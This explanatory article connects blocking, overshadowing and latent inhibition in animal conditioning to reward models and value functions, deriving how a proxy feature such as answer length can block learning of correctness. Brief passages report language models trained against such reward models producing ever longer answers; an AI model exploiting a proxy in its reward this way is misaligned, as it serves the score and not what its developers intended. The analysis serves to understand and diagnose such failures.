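# Blocking, overshadowing and latent inhibition in reward models and value functions

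## Conditioning, prediction error and learned reward signals

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another model's output. Developers usually train it on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training adjusts the network until it tends to score the marked answer higher. Developers can then train a language model further, using that score as its reward. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in most of the comparisons. A person who marks an answer because it is correct will then usually favour the longer answer unintentionally. The network can fit those marks by learning to recognise correctness, measure length, or do some of both, and length is much easier to learn. Learning about length may interfere with learning about correctness.

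Real preference datasets often favor longer answers only mildly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (general questions with human labels), 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in RLCD, a synthetic dialogue set. Yet the reward models they trained on these sets gave scores that correlated strongly with length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Correlations and agreement rates are on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure over-reliance on length, and longer answers may in fact be better on average. However, WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers but produced the strongest correlation, which that preference alone does not explain.

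Not every dataset or reward model favours length so clearly. For HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives a mean length of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones. Some recent reward models even penalise long answers, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

### Cues, outcomes and three effects

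Psychologists observed this kind of competition in conditioning experiments long before machine learning researchers did. In these experiments, an animal perceives a cue, such as a tone or a light, and shortly afterwards receives an outcome, such as food or a shock. After enough pairings, it responds to the cue before the outcome arrives. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that had preceded their food. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* points out that the response does not grow if the experimenter randomises the relative timing of the two events, so exposure to both is not enough.

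A cue is anything a learner, animal or machine, can use to predict an outcome. In a reward model, for example, the length of an answer is a cue and the human preference label is an outcome. A cue's associative strength is how strongly it predicts the outcome on its own. In a linear model, this is the cue's weight.

Blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats, is weak learning about a new cue because a cue trained earlier already predicts the outcome. Overshadowing is weaker learning about a cue trained together with another cue than about the same cue trained alone. A related effect in neural networks is called gradient starvation. Latent inhibition is slow learning about a cue that the learner first met repeatedly with no outcome. The connection between these three effects and reward models is easiest to see in a learning rule that psychologists wrote to explain blocking and overshadowing.

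### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣVⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue i, and ΔVᵢ is its change on that trial. The factor αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the cue's salience, which is higher for a loud tone than for a faint one. The factor β, also between 0 and 1, is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ represents the size of the outcome as the maximum associative strength it can support, and is zero on a trial without an outcome. The last term, the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, is the learner's prediction. The bracket is therefore the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. The associative strengths of absent cues do not change.

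In this example, a tone has salience 0.6, a light has salience 0.2, β is 0.5, the outcome is 1, and both cues start with zero strength. On each trial, the tone's strength grows by 0.3 times the error and the light's by 0.1 times. The last column gives the light's strength when it appears with the same outcome but without the tone.

| Trial | Prediction | Error | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards | Light without the tone |
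|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

On the first trial, the tone does not affect learning about the light. From the second trial on, the tone already predicts part of the outcome, so less error remains to drive learning about either cue. The cues compete only because the rule updates both from the same prediction error.

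Earlier models computed a separate error for each cue from that cue's own strength (λ − Vᵢ), rather than one error shared by all the cues present. Under such a rule, the light would reach 0.27 after three trials whether or not the tone was there.

Prediction error can also reduce the strength of cues. If a tone and a light are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the same single outcome, the prediction is 2 and the error is −1. Both cues lose strength, although the outcome has followed every presentation. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* compares this to a barista who is used to a dollar tip from each of two customers. When they arrive together and leave one dollar between them, the barista expects less from each next time. Rescorla reported the corresponding drop in animals in 1970.

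Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that the rule does not represent time within a trial and fails to explain latent inhibition. It cannot explain latent inhibition because a new cue has strength zero, so presenting it without an outcome produces an error of zero, and the rule predicts no learning from that experience.

### The delta rule and the temporal-difference error

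In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that psychologists and engineers had arrived at nearly the same equation. The engineers' version, from 1960, is the delta rule, also called the Widrow-Hoff or least-mean-squares rule. It follows from gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces a loss.

Let a linear model predict the outcome r by r̂ = Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if cue i is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the loss be the squared error (r − r̂)². The derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is −2xᵢ(r − r̂). Stepping against it, with the 2 folded into a step size η, gives

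Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (r − r̂)

With V for w, λ for r and αᵢβ for η, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

The delta rule still differs from the Rescorla–Wagner rule in two small ways. Its features can take any value instead of only marking a cue as present or absent, and in its simplest form it has a single step size, η, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each cue its own salience. The second difference largely disappears once features can vary in scale. If a feature takes the value s when present, a gradient step changes its weight by ηs times the error, and so changes its contribution to the prediction (s times the weight) by ηs² times the error. For a given error, doubling a feature's scale quadruples how fast its contribution changes, so a feature with large values behaves like a salient cue, such as a loud tone.

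These results follow algebraically for any linear model trained on squared error. They may not hold in a deep network, where training also changes the features.

The delta rule predicts one immediate outcome. An agent that acts over many steps needs an estimate of all the reward still to come, and a value function supplies one. The value of a state s is the expected sum

v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

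where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since the learner cannot wait for the whole sum, it uses its own estimate for the next state, s′, in place of everything after the present reward. The resulting prediction error is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s)

If the learner values the present state at 0.5 and the next at 0.8, receives no reward in between and uses a γ of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the estimate for the present state should rise. For a linear value function the update is Δwᵢ = η xᵢ δ, which is the delta rule with a new error. Setting γ to zero removes the next state's value from the error and leaves the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Every feature of the state still shares a single error. Training a neural network as a value function works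 the same way, except that the derivative of v̂ with respect to each parameter replaces xᵢ. The update treats the target, r + γv̂(s′), as fixed.

In another of Pavlov's experiments, a dog that already salivated to a metronome saw a black square just before the metronome sounded, and no food followed. After ten such trials, it salivated at the square. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this, because no outcome occurred. Temporal-difference learning can, because the metronome's estimated value takes the place of an outcome in the prediction error. But if a value function overrates one state because of a misleading cue, the same calculation carries the mistake into the training targets for the states that lead to it.

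### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model never sees a numerical outcome. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, describe the usual construction: a pretrained language model with an added layer, the scoring head, that outputs one number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. To train it on comparisons, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

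p = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss for a pair in which the person chose y⁺ is −log p. Its derivative with respect to the score gap is −(1 − p), so gradient descent widens the gap in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the choice the person made. For a reward model that is linear in its features, the step on each weight is

Δwᵢ = η (1 − p)(xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

Here 1 − p acts as the prediction error, and again all the features share it. The error is 0.5 at a score gap of 0, about 0.12 at a gap of 2, and about 0.02 at a gap of 4. So if length alone has already opened a gap of 4 on a pair, correctness receives less than a twentieth of the signal it would have received from that pair at the start.

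The match with conditioning is close but inexact. The Rescorla-Wagner error reaches zero once the cues fully predict the outcome, whereas 1 − p only approaches zero, so learning slows without stopping. The update also depends on how the two answers differ in each feature, so a pair of equally long answers has no direct effect on the weight for length. Pairs that contradict the easy cue cause large updates. Suppose a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, and the model's weight on length has put the score gap at −2. Then p is 0.12 and the error is 0.88, more than seven times the error on a pair where length has put the gap at +2. The resulting update raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length.

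The reward model's scores then guide further training of the language model, commonly through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that usually trains a value function as well. If the reward model overweights a cue, this training rewards the language model for producing more of it. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

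### Proxy and intended features

The intended feature is the property designers want to reward, such as correctness. A proxy feature, of which length is the standard example, goes along with the intended feature in the training data but is not what designers want to reward. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes such shortcuts as features that correlate with human preference without causing it, and includes the identity of the model that wrote the answer as an example.

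*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal distinction, based on a fixed list of features and a fixed distribution of prompts and answers. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known; otherwise it is structurally relevant. The classification therefore depends on the distribution and on which other features are listed. If long answers contain more useful detail and no listed feature measures detail, length is structurally relevant, though a designer who wants the detail and not the words would still call it a proxy. The designer's definition is more useful for asking what a reward model failed to learn, but it requires specifying the intended feature and measuring it separately.

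Length is hard to separate from quality. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to evaluate quality, the longer output was also the one constructed to be better in 99.3% of cases. A follow-up reversed which output was longer, but this did not cleanly separate the two, because rewriting an answer to a new length can also change its quality. Mathematics makes the separation easier, since a correct solution can be brief or wordy. *One Bias After Another* compares a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one to test whether wordiness alone ever makes a reward model prefer the incorrect answer.

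When two features always vary together, a learner cannot determine from comparisons which one matters. Suppose the longer answer is correct in every pair, and the two answers always differ by the same amount on both features. A reward model with all its weight on length, one with all its weight on correctness and one that splits the same total between them then predict every label equally well. More pairs of the same kind do not help; Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that preference data leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size. Under gradient descent in a linear model, the split depends on each feature's initial weight and how fast that weight changes.

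## Blocking in animals and how it is tested

Leon Kamin gave one cue a head start over another by training rats on it before adding the second.

### Kamin's experiments

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, first taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. While they pressed, he presented a three-minute cue, either a noise or a light, that ended with a half-second shock. A rat that has learned to fear the cue stops pressing during it. Kamin measured this with the suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the cue had no effect, and a ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing completely.

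The main experiment had three phases. The rats first received 16 pairings of the noise with shock, enough to bring their ratio for the noise close to zero. They then received eight pairings of the combined noise and light with the same shock. Finally, Kamin turned on the light alone, without a shock. Other groups had different training before the same test. Each group had 8 to 20 rats.

| First training | Second training | Median ratio for the light alone |
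|---|---|---|
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| None | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |
| Noise and light, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |

Rats trained with both cues from the start almost stopped pressing when the light came on, so eight pairings were enough to make the light a strong signal even with the noise present. For rats trained earlier with the noise, the light had no more effect after the same eight pairings than it had on rats that had never seen it. Kamin found the same pattern when he used the light to block the noise.

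The drop below 0.44, the ratio for rats new to the light, roughly measures how much a group had learned about the light. The drop is 0.39 for the rats that started with both cues and about zero for the blocked rats, so the blocking index is about 1. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* (1968), Kamin reported a ratio of 0.26 when only four noise trials came first, which gives an index of about 0.5. These figures are approximate because the ratio may not change in proportion to associative strength.

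Blocking was still complete when the rats received 24 compound trials (those with both cues together) instead of 8. But when Kamin paired the noise with shock on four trials, then presented it 12 times without shock before adding the light, the rats learned about the light roughly as well as the controls. Blocking therefore required the noise to still predict the shock when the light was introduced.

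Kamin found that rats learned something about the light even when blocking seemed complete. After blocking training, he paired the light alone with shock four times. The median ratio over those trials was 0.28, against 0.38 for rats new to the light. Rats that had received one compound trial instead of eight also scored 0.28. The rats given eight trials had apparently learned a little about the light on the first one and nothing measurable after that.

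### Why the control groups matter

In Kamin's experiment, A is the first cue and B is the added cue. The rats that began with both cues learned about B well, although they received the same cues and the same eight pairings as the rats that began with A. The second group's weak response to B therefore can't be explained by B being too faint to learn about or by A overshadowing it from the start.

Blocking and overshadowing can favour different cues. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape during a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel learns little about it, although smell is the more salient cue.

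Kamin's blocked rats had also received more shocks than the controls, 24 rather than eight, and the 16 earlier shocks might have changed how they learned about anything. Another group had the same trials as the blocked group but received the two kinds of training in reverse order. These rats learned more about the light than the blocked rats did, even though more time had passed since they last saw it.

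Many later experimenters train the control animals on a different cue, C, in the first phase. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) used this design throughout. It gives both groups the same number of cues and outcomes, and leaves A new to the control animals when the compound trials begin. But if C resembles A, the control animals will already partly expect the outcome when A and B appear. This blocks B in the control group too and makes the measured effect smaller.

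Another control presents A and the outcome the same number of times in the first phase, but separately. This can exaggerate blocking because an animal may learn that A signals the absence of the outcome, which makes the outcome more surprising after A and B than it would be if A were new.

### Unblocking

In unblocking, animals learn about B when the outcome changes as B is added. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes at the start of the compound trials, the ratio for the light was 0.14, compared with 0.45 in the standard blocking procedure. Rats that received the stronger shock in both phases had a ratio of 0.36, which was not significantly different from the standard result. Learning was therefore restored by the change in the shock rather than by its strength alone.

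The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this. A's associative strength matches the old shock, so a larger shock produces a positive prediction error, which strengthens both A and B.

Other kinds of unblocking are harder to explain with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Kamin also restored learning by adding an unexpected second shock five seconds after the usual one. In rats with no earlier training, this extra shock did not speed up learning, so it did not seem to work as a stronger outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa note that later experimenters unblocked learning by reducing the reward or changing its sensory properties. Under the rule, a smaller reward gives a negative error, which should push B's strength below zero, and a reward with a new flavour but the same value should give no error.

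### Prediction error or attention?

Kamin's data showed that the trained rats noticed the light, although he had first suspected that they did not. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first trial with the light added, before the shock arrived. The light had made the rats slightly less fearful. When no shock followed the compound, rats began treating it differently from the noise after a single trial.

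Pearce and Hall (1980) divide the remaining theories of failed conditioning by whether the outcome or the cue loses its power to produce learning. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule it is the outcome, because A already predicts it and so leaves no prediction error from which to learn about B.

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals instead learn to attend less to the blocked cue, B. They attend to the best available predictor, and B's associability falls because B predicts the outcome no better than A does. An animal can discover this only after the outcome of the first compound trial, so B should gain strength normally on that trial. B should also remain hard to learn about later, even when it becomes useful. Mackintosh and Turner reported slower later learning about B in rats in 1971, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict.

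Kamin found that rats learned as much about the added stimulus from one compound trial as from eight. Mackintosh's account can explain this, but so can an account based on prediction error, because the rats were less sure of the shock on the first compound trial and some prediction error remained.

Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, ran a sharper test on thirsty crickets. They paired a visual pattern with water four times, then presented the pattern and an odour together with water once. These crickets showed no significant increase in preference for the odour. Crickets that had received the pattern and water separately in the first phase did learn to prefer the odour, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.0096). A prediction-error account predicts blocking on the first compound trial,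 but Mackintosh's does not. The trained crickets still extended their mouthparts towards the odour, which suggests they had noticed it.

The same team then removed the second cue, in an experiment they call auto-blocking. They gave crickets epinastine, a drug that blocks receptors for octopamine, a signalling chemical that crickets need for learning about rewards, and then paired an odour with water four times. In Terao and colleagues' model of the cricket brain, the drug prevents the insect from learning to approach the odour but still lets the odour come to predict water. One more pairing the next day, without the drug, should therefore produce no prediction error and no learning. The crickets showed no measurable learning, whereas crickets that had received the odour and water separately under the drug learned from a single pairing (p = 0.0017 for the difference).

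Terao and Mizunami (2017) found the same pattern in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, using salt water as a punishment and flupentixol to block dopamine receptors. Epinastine did not produce auto-blocking in this study, so the effect was specific to the chemical system involved.

Auto-blocking counts against any account that requires two cues to compete, but it does not rule out every theory of attention. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) set out a version of Pearce and Hall's rule in *PALMS*, a simulator of conditioning models. In this version, a cue loses associability once its outcome is well predicted, whether or not other cues are present. That rule would also produce slow learning the next day if the crickets formed the prediction under the drug. It has more difficulty explaining blocking after one compound trial, because the odour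 was new and should still have had high associability. Both interpretations of auto-blocking also assume that the drug left the prediction intact, which the experimenters inferred from behaviour and did not measure.

### Competition at the test, and reasoning

Under the comparator hypothesis, which Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel developed in the 1980s, the animal learns about B normally, but A and B compete only at the test. When B appears, the animal compares B's association with the outcome to A's, and responds weakly because A's is stronger. Weakening A's association after training should therefore strengthen the response to B.

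Kamin presented the noise 12 times without shock after the compound trials, and the rats still showed no fear of the light. But later experimenters did report recovery from blocking. The comparator hypothesis was meant to explain this kind of result, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain because it leaves the strength of an absent cue unchanged. Some blocked cues may therefore have associations that the usual test does not reveal.

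Another possibility is that animals reason about causes. If A and B both caused shock, the two together should produce a bigger shock than A alone. The shock is no bigger, so B is not a cause. This inference requires that the effects of causes add up and that a bigger shock is possible.

Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Reasoning Rats*, tested both conditions, with 12 rats in each group. In one experiment, some rats first learned that two other cues each preceded a shock, and that the two together preceded the same shock. These rats then showed no blocking, with a standardised difference between blocked and control rats (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of −0.07. In rats that had received as many shocks without this pretraining, the difference was 1.53 in one condition and 2.48 in another. In another experiment, rats experienced two strengths of shock before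 training. Blocking was absent when training used the stronger shock (0.01) and large when it used the weaker one (about 1.4).

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts neither result, because A still predicts the outcome regardless of the rats' earlier experience with other cues or with shocks alone. However, teaching rats that outcomes add up did not reliably increase blocking. A simpler possible explanation for the first experiment is that training on pairs of other cues changed how much the rats carried over their expectations from a single cue to a pair, though this would not obviously explain the effect of the stronger shock.

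The blocking effect can be small in people. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) describes an experiment in which 200 participants judged which foods caused an allergy. The standardised blocking effect was 0.15. It was larger when the task made clear that allergic reactions add up, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136).

### The dopamine evidence

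If learning depends on prediction error, something in the brain should signal it. Dudhabhate and Costa describe recordings from macaques in which 55% to 80% of dopamine neurons fired more for an unexpected reward, did not respond to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz tested blocking in monkeys in 2001. The monkeys learned that juice followed one picture and not another. Each picture then appeared together with a new one, and juice followed both pairs. Afterwards, dopamine neurons responded little to the blocked picture, which had been paired with the picture that already predicted juice. They responded more to the other new picture, which had been shown when the juice was a surprise.

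This showed a correlation, and in 2013 Steinberg and colleagues tested for causation by using light to activate dopamine neurons in rats when the expected reward arrived during the compound phase. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, this unblocked learning about the added cue. An artificial burst of dopamine can therefore substitute for a missing prediction error. The burst might also make the reward seem larger or draw attention to the cue, either of which could also restore learning.

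Later findings complicate the idea that dopamine simply signals a reward prediction error. The activity of dopamine neurons varies with where in the brain they project. In one target area, dopamine also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The standard temporal-difference error does not predict this ramp, although Dudhabhate and Costa note that a modified value function can account for it. The unblocking caused by changed sensory properties is also hard to explain with an error that tracks only value.

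### Fifteen failures to replicate

Maes and colleagues wanted a dependable blocking procedure for studying the brain, but they failed to find blocking in 15 experiments. They used rats and mice, and both shock and food. The experiments were all the animal work on blocking that Beckers, the senior author, had done since 2004, except two early studies that had also failed and whose details were lost. Two of the 15 closely followed procedures from an earlier paper by Beckers and colleagues, who had found large effects.

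The first four experiments each started with 20 to 24 mice. No comparison was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.15. Maes and colleagues estimated that each experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. That estimate is too high if journals mostly publish the largest effects. The last of the 15 experiments was larger and exactly repeated a published protocol, but it also found no blocking. Maes and colleagues concluded that blocking is harder to produce than the literature suggests and that its boundary conditions are unknown, though they did not deny that it exists.

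Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that ten of the experiments used sounds for both A and B. Several models assume that animals tend to treat a pair of similar cues as a new whole. Less of what they learned about A then carries over to the pair, which leaves some prediction error for B. In three others, including the exact replication, the control animals barely responded to B, so there was little responding for blocking to reduce. That left two surprising failures, both in mice, which Soto attributed to chance or to tones that were too salient for lights to block.

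The problem with the control animals is serious and removes the most convincing of the 15 results. The argument about similar cues is weaker. Soto acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no one had directly tested whether such cues reduce blocking, and Beckers and colleagues used only sounds for A and B when they found their large effects.

Maes and colleagues replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018). According to Seraganian's *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (2022), they argued that there was no good reason to expect similar cues to prevent blocking, and cited evidence that rats generalise less between a familiar sound and a new one. Seraganian objected that even this reduced generalisation could be enough to disrupt blocking.

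Seraganian sided with Soto and added two criticisms. First, Maes and colleagues averaged up to ten test trials, whereas Kamin analysed only the first. B appeared without the outcome in these trials, so both groups would gradually stop responding. But Kamin also said that using all four of his test trials would not have changed his conclusions, and Beckers and colleagues found large effects while averaging three. Averaging could therefore hide a weak effect, but probably not a strong one. Second, Maes and colleagues relied on a single kind of control group, which risked animals generalising from C. Seraganian also cited his own pigeon experiments, in which a visual cue blocked another visual cue as effectively as a sound did. This counts against Soto's main explanation.

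Blocking is real, but it does not always appear when one cue is trained first. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) likewise call it parameter dependent. Terao and colleagues note that attempts to find it in fruit flies failed and that it is not robust in honeybees. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, found that even the same sequence of cues and rewards can give different results. With short gaps between trials, eight rats that could start each trial themselves showed blocking, but eight partners that received the same trials passively did not.

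The published successes are also weak evidence of how often blocking occurs, because few laboratories report all their attempts the way Maes and colleagues did.

### A checklist for trained models

An experiment on a trained model can go wrong in many of the same ways. Suppose that A is a proxy feature, such as length, and B is the intended feature, such as correctness. Before a result counts as blocking, the experiment should show the following:

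1. **The model can learn B.** When trained on B without A, with the same number of examples, it gives B a clear associative strength.
2. **A already predicts the outcome.** The prediction error is small at the end of the first phase, and stays small on the first examples that contain both A and B.
3. **Only the first phase differs.** The blocked and control models receive the same examples, outcomes and training settings in the second phase.
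4. **The controls learn more about B.** One control starts the second phase untrained, which rules out overshadowing and poor salience. Another first trains on an unrelated cue, C, for as long as the blocked model trains on A. This rules out a general loss of the ability to learn after long training.
5. **The test isolates B.** Test examples vary B while A stays fixed, and the model does not train on them. The control must respond clearly to B, or there is nothing to block.
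6. **The effect recurs.** The experimenter repeats the training from several random starting points and reports the blocking index for every run, including those without an effect.
7. **The effect depends on what A predicts.** Less training on A should weaken blocking, and changing the outcome so that A no longer predicts it should restore learning about B.
8. **The model has failed to learn B, and is not merely failing to use it.** The experimenter removes A's influence after training and tests B again. If a strong response to B appears without further training, the model had learned about B after all.

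## Whether gradient descent produces blocking

In a linear model, gradient descent on squared error produces blocking whenever the new cue appears only alongside one that already predicts the outcome. The Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models produces it too, but the effect weakens very slowly as training continues. Both results are derived algebraically for small linear models and are only hypotheses for large networks.

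### Squared error

In one example, a linear model has a proxy feature A and an intended feature B, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The outcome is 1, both weights start at zero, and each trial changes the weight of every feature present by α times the error. Only A appears in the first phase. Each trial multiplies the error by 1 − α, so after p trials the error is (1 − α)ᵖ and A's weight is 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ. With α at 0.3 and ten trials, the error is 0.028 and A's weight is 0.972.

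In the second phase A and B appear together with the same outcome. Both weights receive the same update on every trial, so they split the remaining error equally, and B ends with half of 0.028, or 0.014. A control model that spent the first phase on an unrelated feature still has an error of 1 when the joint trials begin, so its B ends at 0.5. The blocking index is one minus the ratio of B's weight after blocking to its weight in the control, which gives 1 − 0.014/0.5 = 0.972. In general,

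blocking index = 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

B's weight in the blocked model is 2.8% of its weight in the control after any number of joint trials, because each joint trial shrinks the error by the same factor in both models. For the same reason, the percentage does not depend on B's salience.

Kamin's rat data roughly fit this formula. With a rate of 0.16, the formula gives 0.50 after four noise trials and 0.94 after 16, compared with about 0.5 and 1 in the rats.

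Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the joint trials perfectly, so the result depends on the starting point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent from zero on such a problem finds the solution with the smallest weights overall, which here is 0.5 and 0.5. From any other start, it finds the nearest solution. The solution nearest to (0.972, 0) is (0.986, 0.014), which is the blocked model.

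*The Order Is The Message* (2026) identifies the term through which the order of training data affects learning. It is the step size times the second batch's Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of its loss) times the first batch's gradient. This term measures how much a step on the first batch changes the second batch's gradient. In the example here, one trial with A alone lowers the error on the next joint trial from 1 to 0.7, so B gains 0.21 instead of 0.30. If the joint trial comes first, B gains 0.30 and the later trial with A alone does not change B. In a linear model, the term is zero when the two batches have no features in common.

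The derivation also applies to a linear value function if the training target stays fixed. In practice, the target moves as the estimates for later states change, which matters for agents trained in stages.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Now let the chosen answer exceed the rejected one by one unit of length and one unit of correctness in every pair. The score gap z is the sum of the two weights. Each weight grows in proportion to the error, 1/(1 + eᶻ), so z grows at twice that rate. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, integrating gives

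z + eᶻ = z₀ + e^(z₀) + 2t

where z₀ is the score gap at the start and t is the amount of training, meaning the step size times the number of steps.

The blocked model starts with a weight of 4 on length and 0 on correctness. Reaching 4 takes about 58 units of earlier training on pairs that differ only in length. The control starts with both weights at 0. The figures below are original calculations from this equation and do not describe any trained reward model.

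| Units of joint training | Correctness weight, blocked | Correctness weight, control | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 3.80 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 2.95 | 4.95 | 0.40 |

Ten separate steps of size 1, in place of continuous training, give 0.16 and 1.51 in the first row, so the approximation matters little.

Blocking fades slowly because the Bradley-Terry error shrinks without reaching zero. After a long training time t, the blocking index is close to 4/ln(2t), so it would take about 10¹⁷ units of training time to fall to 0.1.

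Even this overstates the recovery, because the two weights receive identical updates and the weight on length stays exactly 4 above the weight on correctness throughout training. The blocking index alone does not show how this gap affects new pairs. If the correct answer in a new pair is one unit better on correctness and one unit shorter, the blocked model scores it 4 lower than the wrong answer and gives it a 1.8% chance of being preferred, however long training lasts. The control is indifferent. If the correct answer is two units better on correctness and still one unit shorter, the control prefers it from the start, while the blocked model needs about 81,000 units of training to do so.

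Soudry and colleagues' main theorem describes the long-run behavior of gradient descent on separable data, where some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. From any starting point, the weights grow as ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ points in the direction that separates the pairs by the widest margin. Their direction therefore converges to that of ŵ, but the gap shrinks only as 1/log t. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, but it need not vanish. In the example above, ŵ gives length and correctness equal weight, and the remainder preserves the head start of 4.

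Developers of reward models usually stop training long before any such limit. *RLBFF* (2025), which compares several kinds of reward model, trained its Bradley-Terry model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) because such models are known to overfit beyond that. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes one epoch as standard practice, although eight of the 18 best models trained for that study used two. A second epoch doubles t, which lowers the blocking index from 0.89 to 0.85 if the first epoch ended at 10 units, and from 0.52 to 0.48 if it ended at 1,000 units. One or two extra epochs would therefore not eliminate blocking in a reward model of this kind.

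Blocking requires a first phase in which length alone predicts the label, and training on one shuffled dataset has no such phase. Length's head start would have to come from earlier training, for example if a developer took a reward model that already favoured length and continued training it on better comparisons. An easy feature can also gain a head start within a single run, as in gradient starvation.

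The logarithmic slowdown also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A gradient that is small throughout the second phase can therefore still produce sizeable steps, so the blocking index should fall faster than in the table. This is inferred from Adam's update rule, not measured. Soudry and colleagues note that switching to Adam changes the solution that training approaches.

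### When order cannot matter

The order of training cannot affect the final weights if the loss has exactly one minimum and training reaches it. A strictly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction, has at most one minimum. Neither example above has a single minimum, because raising the weight on length and lowering the weight on correctness by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

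A strictly convex loss may have no minimum. With a single weight and a single comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is strictly convex but keeps falling as the weight grows, so no finite weight minimizes it.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, supplies both conditions in a linear model. In the squared-error example, a penalty of strength 0.01 with a step size of 0.3 removes 0.3% of the difference between the two weights on each trial. The difference halves in about 230 trials and eventually disappears. But reward-model training uses far smaller step sizes. *RLBFF* searched step sizes of one to three millionths. At one millionth, even a penalty of 0.1 would shrink a weight by only 0.1% over 10,000 steps. Weight decay may therefore do almost nothing within one epoch, even if it guarantees that order does not matter eventually.

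Data in which the features disagree reverse blocking much faster. The blocked Bradley-Terry model starts with a weight of 4 on length and 0 on correctness. If the correct answer is one unit shorter instead of longer in 10% of the pairs, the model's initial error is 0.98 on those pairs and 0.018 on the others. The weight on correctness at first grows more than six times as fast as it would without those pairs, and the weight on length falls. The two weights are equal after about 25 units of training, whereas without those pairs the difference between them never shrinks.

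Human labels also contradict one another, so often no set of weights ranks every pair correctly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) analyses data that are separable in one direction but not in others. The weights grow without limit along the separable direction, and their components in the other directions converge to values that minimise a loss. If every change to the weights lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others, the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear model has a single finite minimum, and the starting point no longer matters once training reaches it.

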